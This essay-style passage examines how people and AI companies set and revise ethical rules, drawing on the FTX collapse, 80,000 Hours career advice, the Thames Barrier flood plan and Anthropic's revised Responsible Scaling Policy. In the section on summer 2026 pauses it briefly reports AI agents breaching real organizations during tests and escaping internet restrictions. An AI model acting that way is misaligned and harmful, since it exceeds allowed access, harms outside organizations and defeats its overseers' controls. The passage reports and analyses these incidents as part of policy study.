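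Testing whether Bankman-Fried's way of reasoning makes fraud more likely would require comparing founders who reason as he did with similar founders who don't. If the true fraud rates were 2% and 1%, the comparison would need about 2,300 founders of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. His is the one famous case, and people noticed his reasoning largely because FTX collapsed.

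The collapse of FTX is evidence of how far the damage from one person's misconduct can spread. Bankman-Fried had been the largest single source of money committed to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. 80,000 Hours had presented him on its podcast as a positive example of an ambitious career, and had to withdraw the endorsement when FTX collapsed. Projects that had done nothing wrong found it harder to raise money. This supports using a large figure for the loss from a mistaken exception in the reliability calculation for breaking a rule, but it doesn't help estimate how often apparent exceptions are real.

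### Changing the way one calculates

People working on AI risk have proposed three kinds of personal rule. Some forbid an action altogether, some set a default that strong enough reasons can override, and some limit how a person decides, for example by requiring them to consult others first.

Karnofsky's advice belongs with the rules that limit how people make decisions. Two months before FTX collapsed, he warned that maximizing is dangerous unless you are sure you are maximizing the right thing, and that effective altruism is about maximizing something its members can't define or measure. He thought the movement mostly avoided the danger because of its members' good judgment and dislike of extremes, not because of its ideas. He wanted them to keep tempering those ideas with pluralism and moderation. After the collapse he stood by most of this, but said he would now be less reassuring and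 wasn't sure what to do about the problem. His diagnosis looks right, but moderation is hard to use as a rule because nobody can check whether they have been moderate enough.

Christiano offers a more definite procedure in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He picks the option whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that choosing an action causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Suppose passing on a friend's secret would do 5 units of good now, and having her confidence has been worth 20. If she had known he would pass the secret on, she wouldn't have told him, so he values passing it on at 5 − 20 = −15 and keeps quiet.

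Christiano also argues that secrecy gives a betrayer less protection than it seems to. Suppose a colleague has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing a betrayal. He expects her to react about ten times as strongly in the second case, partly because people treat cheating that was likely to stay hidden as better evidence of character. If her reaction costs the betrayer 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second, the expected cost is the same:

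0.5 × 10 = 0.05 × 100 = 5

A commenter objected that people's anger doesn't follow such a formula and that they rarely know how likely discovery was. The exact factor of ten does look convenient, but a smaller factor would still matter. If she reacted only three times as strongly, the expected penalty would be 1.5 units, three times what the betrayer would calculate by assuming her reaction stays the same.

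Christiano treats a promise as one more consideration to weigh, not as a firm rule, and says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give the answer away. He thinks rules such as "my word is inviolable" ask too much, because the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks they achieve too little, because an ally bound only by the literal content of his word isn't worth much more than one with no scruples.

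*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) argues for ruling out some actions entirely instead. People trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation, and they may be just as wary of someone whose integrity rests only on its results. This objection is serious because Christiano's procedure is supposed to earn trust. He has since moved some way toward this view. Six years after the original post, he wrote that his attempts to derive moral intuitions from consequences involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error", although he still tried to behave with integrity.

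### Defaults about harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* recommends avoiding, by default, careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem larger. It rejects "do no harm" as a rule for choosing a career because every career does some harm. Doctors, for example, sometimes make fatal mistakes.

Several of the guide's reasons against taking a harmful job repeat the general case against trusting one's own calculations, but others are specific to careers. A harmful job can damage the reputation of a whole movement, and working among unethical people can change a person's character. A harmless job that is almost as good is often available. Someone who wants a high income to give away could, for example, work in venture capital instead of marketing financial products deceptively. The guide also cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which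 only 24% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, and concludes that people who care only about consequences should allow for being wrong about ethics.

Exceptions are possible. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jewish workers. To separate cases like his from ordinary rationalization, 80,000 Hours suggests roughly the following test:

1. If the benefits don't exceed the harms, including hidden ones, refuse.
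2. If the benefits are about 100 times the harms, and this is highly certain, the job may be justified.
3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, ask whether the harm is a means to the good result, whether the people harmed haven't consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

The figure of 100 comes from the authors' rough impression of what moral philosophers think. They suggest 10 for people closer to consequentialism and more than 1,000 for those further from it. The threshold gives some protection against optimistic estimates, but almost any plan can pass it if all future generations are counted. In AI, the protection therefore has to come mainly from the requirement of high certainty.

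The 80,000 Hours guide to working at frontier AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024, considers certain safety and information security roles among the best available. It recommends against roles that make models more powerful, and against most business roles, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership and structure. It also rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, because a company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, that person's skill makes things worse.

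*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* proposes a much simpler test, whether a job is legal, but grants that career choice often warrants going beyond heuristics. The test avoids a lot of argument about ordinary industries, but it excludes very little in AI, since the work that worries people most is legal.

An organization can adopt a stricter rule than it recommends to individuals. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruiting, though some people might still have good reason to work there. 80,000 Hours declined to exclude a whole company. It replied that it could still recommend security jobs at a reckless company, because even such a company would want to stop its models from leaking, and the world is safer if they don't leak. Its choice of causes also depends on calculation.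 *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explained that 80,000 Hours had stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it thought the expected impact of AI work had grown dramatically by comparison.

### Joining, staying and leaving

Some people have described how they made such choices, but the reasons they gave publicly may differ from their actual motives. The record is also skewed. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or even mention the agreements, so a lack of complaints from before then is weak evidence that they had none. People who stay have also usually come to believe in the company's decisions, or believed in them from the start.

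Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* gives an unusually detailed account of his job change. He showed it to both employers' communications staff before publishing. His main argument is an informal calculation without numbers. He imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the industry without it. He expects the good things a leading company can do, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger, to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He doesn't treat this judgment as decisive, because his own work could do good even at a company that did harm overall.

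He combined the calculation with limits. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it must approve writing about his work there, but that he can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to quit, and to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. He decided against promising never to move closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

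One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asked Joe Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity, since someone who evaluates Claude's character might conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a great deal of money by saying so. Carlsmith had said he would try to remain comfortable with the equity losing value. The rule the reader suggested, refusing equity, seems better here because it removes the temptation, whereas Carlsmith's plan requires him to notice the temptation's effect on his own judgment. Forethought's later biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, still lists him at Anthropic, which is consistent either with his limits having worked or with their never having been tested.

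People who left OpenAI have mostly given shorter explanations. Jan Leike, who helped lead the safety team that reportedly never got its promised computing power, wrote in May 2024 that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities and had reached a breaking point. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. As they described them, both decisions depended on trust in the leadership, which is closer to the condition in 80,000 Hours' default than to a ban on frontier work or an estimate of expected value. The seven people who left OpenAI in 2021 over differences about safety went on to found Anthropic, so they can't have objected to frontier work in general.

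Some employees with similar worries have stayed. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that current OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and obtained clarifications and commitments. It also lists former employees who found influence elsewhere. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, and Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both staying and leaving can therefore lead to influence. But 80,000 Hours chose these examples to encourage people to act, so they aren't a fair sample of those who stayed or left and don't show which group did more good.

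### What each rule would tell the researcher

The researcher with the job offer would get quite different advice from these rules.

| Type | Rule | Advice on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Never speed up frontier models | Decline |
| Exclusion | Never take an illegal job | None, since the job is legal |
| Default | Avoid seriously harmful jobs | Decline unless the benefits are far larger than the harms |
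| Default | Avoid roles that make models more powerful | Decline unless she has great confidence in the company |
| Limit on deciding | Choose as if everyone would know | Count the effects of being known to accept such offers |
| Limit on deciding | Settle terms first, consult others, be ready to quit | None until she has done these things |

The test for harmful jobs is stricter than her original table. If the chance that the company keeps its promise (p) is 20%, the table favors accepting. But the expected benefit is then 20 units against 10 of harm, a ratio of only 2 to 1, and the ratio would reach only 10 to 1 even if the company were certain to keep its word. She therefore has to ask the further questions. The people whom faster AI progress would endanger haven't consented, so the test suggests refusing. This is a default she can argue against, because another part of the guide says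 a harm that is only a side effect may be acceptable at ratios of 2 to 1 or more.

Her only reason to join is to influence the company's culture or decisions, and 80,000 Hours also warns that this "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join a company.

Christiano's procedure also accounts for how a researcher's policy affects companies' behavior, which the table left out. If AI companies knew that safety researchers would build more capable models in exchange for a vague promise, they would have less reason to keep such promises. If this lowers p from 20% to 5%, she should decline. But she could choose a different policy, such as accepting only promises that outsiders can check and resigning publicly if the company breaks them. A company that knew this would have more reason to keep its word.

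She can also delay her answer and ask the company to put her say over releases in writing. 80,000 Hours recommends looking for costly signs of a company's intentions instead of relying on what its staff say. Suppose she starts with p at 15%, and thinks that a company that meant to honor the promise would agree to written terms 80% of the time, and one that didn't would agree 20% of the time. If it agrees, p rises to

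(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 41%

If the company refuses, p falls to about 4%, below the break-even point of 10%, so the decision could depend on its reply. The 80% and 20% are guesses too, however.

Being ready to quit also changes the calculation. Suppose the 10 units of harm accumulate evenly over five years, and that she would discover a broken promise and leave after one. A broken promise then leads to 2 units of harm instead of 10, and accepting is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%. But this depends on her actually leaving. High pay and having all her friends at the company would make that harder, which is why 80,000 Hours tells people to keep some savings and maintain friendships outside the company. If there is only an even chance that she would leave after a year, and she would otherwise stay for all five, the break-even point rises to about 6%.

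## How rules are revised when circumstances change

Suppose the researcher with the job offer adopted her rule in 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots. Models now use computers and carry out long tasks on their own, so some of her reasons for the rule may be out of date. She needs a way to change it, but if she can rewrite it whenever an attractive offer arrives, it will never exclude anything. AI companies have the same problem with their public commitments, and so do engineers who have to protect a city from the sea without knowing how fast it will rise.

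### A flood plan with movable dates

In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the tidal flood defenses of the Thames Estuary, which protect about 1.4 million people. The plan runs to the end of the century and beyond. It sets how high the walls must be at each stage but leaves the dates open to revision.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review of the plan's first ten years, describes how the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, works with the walls upstream. The walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the gates when a storm threatens to push water over the walls. As the sea rises, more tides will threaten the walls, so the gates will close more often and there will be less time to maintain them. The agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average.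 Before closures reach that limit, it has to raise the upstream walls so that it can let higher tides through.

The closure limit is a *trigger*, an observation named in advance that starts the review or change of a plan. The barrier closed about 200 times in its first four decades, or roughly 5 times a year, but it closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. If one bad year were enough, the trigger would have been set off in 2014, although closures still show no statistically significant increase. Averaging over several years prevents such false alarms but delays the response. If closures rise by 2 a year, the average of the past ten years is 9 below the current figure, so it reaches 50 only when the barrier is already closing 59 times a year. The agency avoids this lag by projecting the height of spring tides, the highest regular tides, and estimating when average closures will reach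 50.

Closures are part of one of the ten indicators that the Environment Agency watches. The others include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and the extent of wildlife habitat. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Most reviews should only change the plan's dates. But the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), which reported on the first five years, notes that some indicators can show that the estuary is changing in unforeseen ways that require a different type of defense.

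The first full revision came out in April 2023. The dates below come from the monitoring review and from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
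| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The monitoring review had already pointed to an earlier date for the upstream walls, because the agency had adopted higher estimates of future sea level rise and of today's spring tides. The review also suggested that the first downstream deadline might move later, because the agency had overestimated the water level from which it measures storm tides. The agency still kept 2040 for the downstream walls. It moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier to leave enough time for planning and approval, but did not change the deadline for the barrier itself.

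The revision also reopened a choice that the 2012 plan had nearly settled. The agency had favored two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at a site called Long Reach. When it redid the economic analysis, the costs and benefits of the options were much closer together, so the agency will keep all seven open until 2040. The drawback is that, until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where many others want the land.

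Nobody will know for decades whether the plan protects London well. So far, the agency has revised it by a procedure it published beforehand, though not always on time. It had promised the new plan for 2022, and it posted a summary of the 15-year monitoring review, due in 2025, in August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The plan's dates may have to change again. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed officials, says that closures will reach 50 a year in 2035 and that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. If those officials are right, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

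### Working backwards from failure

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a general method for making such plans. A planner describes the long-term goal, commits only to short-term actions, and sets up a framework for choosing later ones. RDM mainly tests a plan across many futures before anyone adopts it, whereas this method focuses on how to change the plan afterwards.

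The main concept in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) is the *adaptation tipping point*, the point where an action stops achieving its objectives because conditions have changed. Planners work out the tipping point of each action and which actions could follow it, then draw the possible sequences like lines on a metro map. They also choose signals that show when to switch actions.

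A hypothetical town has sea walls that will fail once the sea has risen 20 cm. The town can raise the walls, which takes 5 years and protects it against a rise of up to 50 cm. Beyond that it will need a barrier, which takes 20 years to build.

| | Sea rises 0.5 cm a year | 1 cm a year | 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start raising the walls | Year 35 | Year 15 | Year 5 |
| Present walls would fail | Year 40 | Year 20 | Year 10 |
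| Start building the barrier | Year 80 | Year 30 | Year 5 |
| Raised walls would fail | Year 100 | Year 50 | Year 25 |

For now, the planners only have to maintain the walls, measure the sea and keep land free for the barrier, whichever column is right. In the last column, the raised walls would be adequate for only 15 years, but the town would still have to raise them because a barrier started today wouldn't be ready by the time the present walls fail.

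The signal to start work has to come well before the tipping point:

signal = tipping point − (rate of rise × building time)

For the barrier, this gives 40 cm if the sea rises 0.5 cm a year and 10 cm if it rises 2 cm a year. The faster the change, the earlier the planners have to act and the less of it they will have seen by then.

AI capabilities have tended to multiply over time, so the equivalent formula divides:

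signal = dangerous level / 2^(building time / doubling time)

If a measure of capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to build, work has to start when models are at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time is three months, work has to start at one sixteenth. An AI company that waits until a model is plainly dangerous will therefore be about a year late with its safeguards. It also has no established way to measure where the dangerous level is.

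### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which resembled the Thames plan. It named levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and linked each level to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

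Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. These included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

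London's planners know how high each wall in the Thames plan has to be, even at stages that are decades away. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, defined its second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined. The company hoped to define them once it understood more capable models better. For those levels, it had promised to pause unless it could meet requirements it had not yet written.

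Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

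Anthropic (2026) explained in an announcement that it had found the capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

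This ambiguity plausibly weakened Anthropic's case for asking other companies and governments to act. Mengesha describes experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know the threshold for disaster, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. But ambiguity alone is no reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever it couldn't rule out that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards. It had used similar reasoning before, when it applied safeguards without being sure that a model had reached the relevant level.

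Its other reasons concerned what one company can do alone. Anthropic had hoped that as AI advanced, governments would see the dangers and help with safeguards that no company could manage by itself. Instead, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A RAND report had also concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

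This is the strongest part of the company's case, because a promise to pause until impossible safeguards exist could mean stopping indefinitely. Whether that would make the world safer depends on its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster with their next model. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the chance of a disaster falls to about 4%. But if its rivals take over its customers, rush, and each become 3% likely to cause a disaster, the chance returns to 5.9%. If the pause persuades one rival to stop as well, the chance falls to 2%. Nobody has evidence to settle which of these cases is closest to the truth.

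Anthropic replaced the pledge with several transparency measures. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and will grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it will also publish a report on the risks from its models, which outside experts will review in certain circumstances. The public may learn more from these disclosures than it did under the old policy, but Anthropic is free to miss its goals, so they don't rule out any action as a firm rule would.

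### What the critics had relied on

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that the company never gave up the right to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Mengesha describes a related clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability level without them. The employee concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and that the company is responsible for that impression.

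A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance. He said that when he asked whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, in almost every conversation they answered that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

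Both accounts can be true, because the written policy had an escape clause and the employees left it out. The commenter's complaint is still fair, because people who trusted Anthropic after those conversations were relying on something the text did not promise. Anthropic also changed the policy for somewhat different reasons from the ones given in the clause. Its announcement doesn't name a rival that had passed a dangerous capability level without safeguards, and it credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

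In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release models when it is satisfied with its own arguments. But he credits the company for admitting this. In his view, openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and is much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

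### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the company and OpenAI each paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency reported, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

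OpenAI paused work after a security breach and after concerns about an unreleased model's capabilities. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, published in September, reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until August 28. Separately, Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

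Only the pause in work on Astra was clearly tied to a level that OpenAI had defined beforehand, and even then the company had to judge whether the model might have reached it. The other pauses look like judgments made after something had gone wrong. So a company can pause without having promised to, which counts against the fear that Anthropic would never pause again without its pledge.

It is weaker evidence about the kind of pause that the original RSP described. Stopping for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident sets a company back far less than stopping until somebody invents better security, and the company may want a short pause anyway to protect its reputation and repair its systems. The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. After another agent got past its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause and, according to the Associated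 Press, said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is confident.

### A threshold that drifts

A government can avoid most of this judgment by basing a rule on something it can count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk have extra duties. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and the estimate doesn't depend on a disputed test of what the model can do.

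The models covered by a fixed threshold for training computation change from year to year. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used to train models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At 4.5 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, so a threshold that only a few models cross today will soon cover many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, engineers are finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If they needed only a third as much each year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, then after two years a model as capable as one at the threshold today could be trained with a ninth of the computation, and the presumption that applies above the threshold would not cover it.

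Reasoning models create a further gap because they do more computation while answering a question. Kolt and colleagues note that this extra computation has given models new abilities, but a count of training operations leaves it out. A company could stay under the threshold by moving computation from training to use, much as banks adjusted what their leverage ratios measured.

The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act and other prominent frameworks provide for changes without specifying what information should prompt them. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency usually fail. But the Commission could still name a few measures to watch, such as how many models exceed the figure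 and how capable the best models below it are, without committing to a particular response.

### Telling learning from giving way

People can change a rule because they have learned something or because keeping it has become unpleasant, and they usually give reasons either way. An outsider who sees only the change and the reasons has to ask how likely this decision-maker was to change the rule without having learned anything.

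Suppose a company comes under pressure to relax a rule 100 times, and the facts justify relaxing it in 30 of them. If the company is free to do as it likes, it relaxes the rule in 90% of the justified cases and 60% of the others:

P(justified, given that it relaxed the rule) = 27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

Now suppose the company adopts safeguards that reduce these figures to 80% and 10%. The chance that a given change is justified rises to 24/(24 + 7), or about 77%, but the company also misses 6 justified changes instead of 3. The figures are invented, but a good safeguard should always stop many more of the bad changes than of the good ones.

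Four questions can do this.

1. *Was the trigger named in advance?* Someone who looks for grounds after she has come to want a change will usually find some. If she named them beforehand, she has only those to work with.
2. *Who may change the rule?* Someone who gains nothing from relaxing it should have to agree. American policy shows what can happen otherwise. An executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and because a president can revoke such an order alone, the next one did so in January 2025.
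3. *Is there a delay?* A real change in the facts will still be there in two months, whereas a tempting offer or a rival's product launch may not be.
4. *Would the change look right if it cost the decider something?* The decision-maker imagines the same quality of evidence supporting a change that would hurt her. If she would then demand better evidence, she should demand it now.

The table applies these questions to the decisions above. The EU has a threshold it could change, but its row describes only how it would make the change.

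| Decision | Trigger named in advance | Who decides | Delay | Effect on the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the Thames deadlines | Yes | The agency, with partners and a public consultation | Years | Earlier work and spending |
| Dropping Anthropic's pledge | Partly | Anthropic | No notice before it took effect | Removes a possibly enormous cost |
| Anthropic's pause | Apparently not | Anthropic | None | Lost weeks of work |
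| OpenAI's pause of work on Astra | Partly | OpenAI | None | Slower work on a flagship model |
| Changing the EU threshold | No | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months | Little direct cost |

The Thames revision does best, although its entry in the last column is less clear than it looks. Spending earlier is a burden, but an agency that builds flood defenses may not mind building more of them. The monitoring review openly reported a lower baseline for storm tides, which counted against spending earlier, and this is better evidence of the agency's good faith.

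Anthropic's revision does badly on most of the questions, which should lower outsiders' confidence in it but doesn't prove it was a mistake. The company may be right that pausing alone would do no good. In its favor, it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, not when the pledge would have stopped a particular training run. The last question is the hardest for Anthropic, because it has shown that it will act on ambiguous evidence when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but it has never had to decide whether equally ambiguous evidence would be enough to make it stop.

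The pauses show why the questions should not be applied mechanically. The companies paused without delay or outside approval, but nobody would want a company to wait two months before stopping a system that is breaking into other people's computers. The questions matter most when a company relaxes a rule, because commercial pressure usually pushes in that direction. A company could therefore let any senior safety official tighten its rules or start a pause immediately, but require outside agreement and a waiting period before it loosens the rules or ends a pause. By that standard, the weak point in the summer's events was that each company made the decision to resume on its own.

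### Revising the rule about jobs

The researcher can set up the same protections for her rule against speeding up frontier models. She is most uncertain about whether faster progress does harm, so her triggers for revising the rule should concern that, not how appealing a particular employer is. She might agree to reconsider the rule if a regulator gained the power to block the release of unsafe models, since faster progress would then be less dangerous. She might also commit to widening the rule to cover sales and fundraising jobs if AI companies started releasing models that had failed the companies' own safety tests.

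She then names two people who don't work for AI companies and would gain nothing from her decision, and promises not to relax the rule until both agree and 60 days have passed. To apply the last question, she imagines that she already worked on training efficiency and that the argument for changing the rule was instead an argument for resigning. If she would have called it speculative in that case, she shouldn't take the job because of it.

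The manager's promise of influence doesn't match either of her triggers, so she declines this offer. If she comes to think that a written, enforceable say over releases ought to count, she can propose it as a new trigger, discuss it with her two friends, and apply it to offers that arrive after the 60 days. If her friends agree and she gets several offers over the next few years, she misses one of them because of the delay. But if this is the only company that would ever give her such a role, she could lose everything the role was worth, and she can't be sure in advance which situation she is in.

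### What the safeguards cost when AI moves fast

A trigger named in advance may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative once models could pass them, and models improved faster than its laboratory trial could be completed. Setting the trigger low, for example at an eighth of the dangerous level, gives people time to prepare but also produces more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Keeping the measurements up to date also takes money and skilled staff, and without them, he argues, monitoring is reduced to occasional check-ins that give no warning. A company can reduce the problem by naming several measures and a date on which it will replace any that have stopped working, but it then has to make sure that the replacements don't quietly relax the rule.

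Approval by outside reviewers is slow, and the reviewers know less than the people they are checking. Anthropic plans to show its reviewers risk reports with few or no deletions, which helps them learn more. But the reports come out every three to six months. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports, so the reviewers may be approving safeguards for a model that the company has already surpassed. Reviewers who worked inside the company could see its tests as they happen, but they would be more likely to befriend the staff and absorb their views.

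Delay does little harm on the Thames because the sea rises only about 1.8 cm in the five years between reviews, at its recent rate, while the next stage of wall-raising adds around 50 cm upstream. In AI, capability could nearly triple during a six-month delay, at the same four-month doubling time. Tightening rules at once and delaying only their relaxation avoids much of this danger, but some rules do harm by staying in force. For example, a rule against sharing details of dangerous capabilities could prevent a company from warning others about a flaw in software they all use. An emergency exception could cover such cases if it expired after 30 days unless the outside reviewers confirmed it, but it would give people in a hurry a strong incentive to call things emergencies.

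Imagining that a change would be against one's own interests takes little time, but it can make people too strict, because some changes are both convenient and right. A researcher who once refused all contact with AI companies might do more good by advising their safety teams, and the fact that this would also help her career doesn't count against it. Someone who takes pride in making sacrifices has the opposite bias and may find a painful change convincing because it is painful. She would do better to ask how she would judge the same change if it did not affect her.
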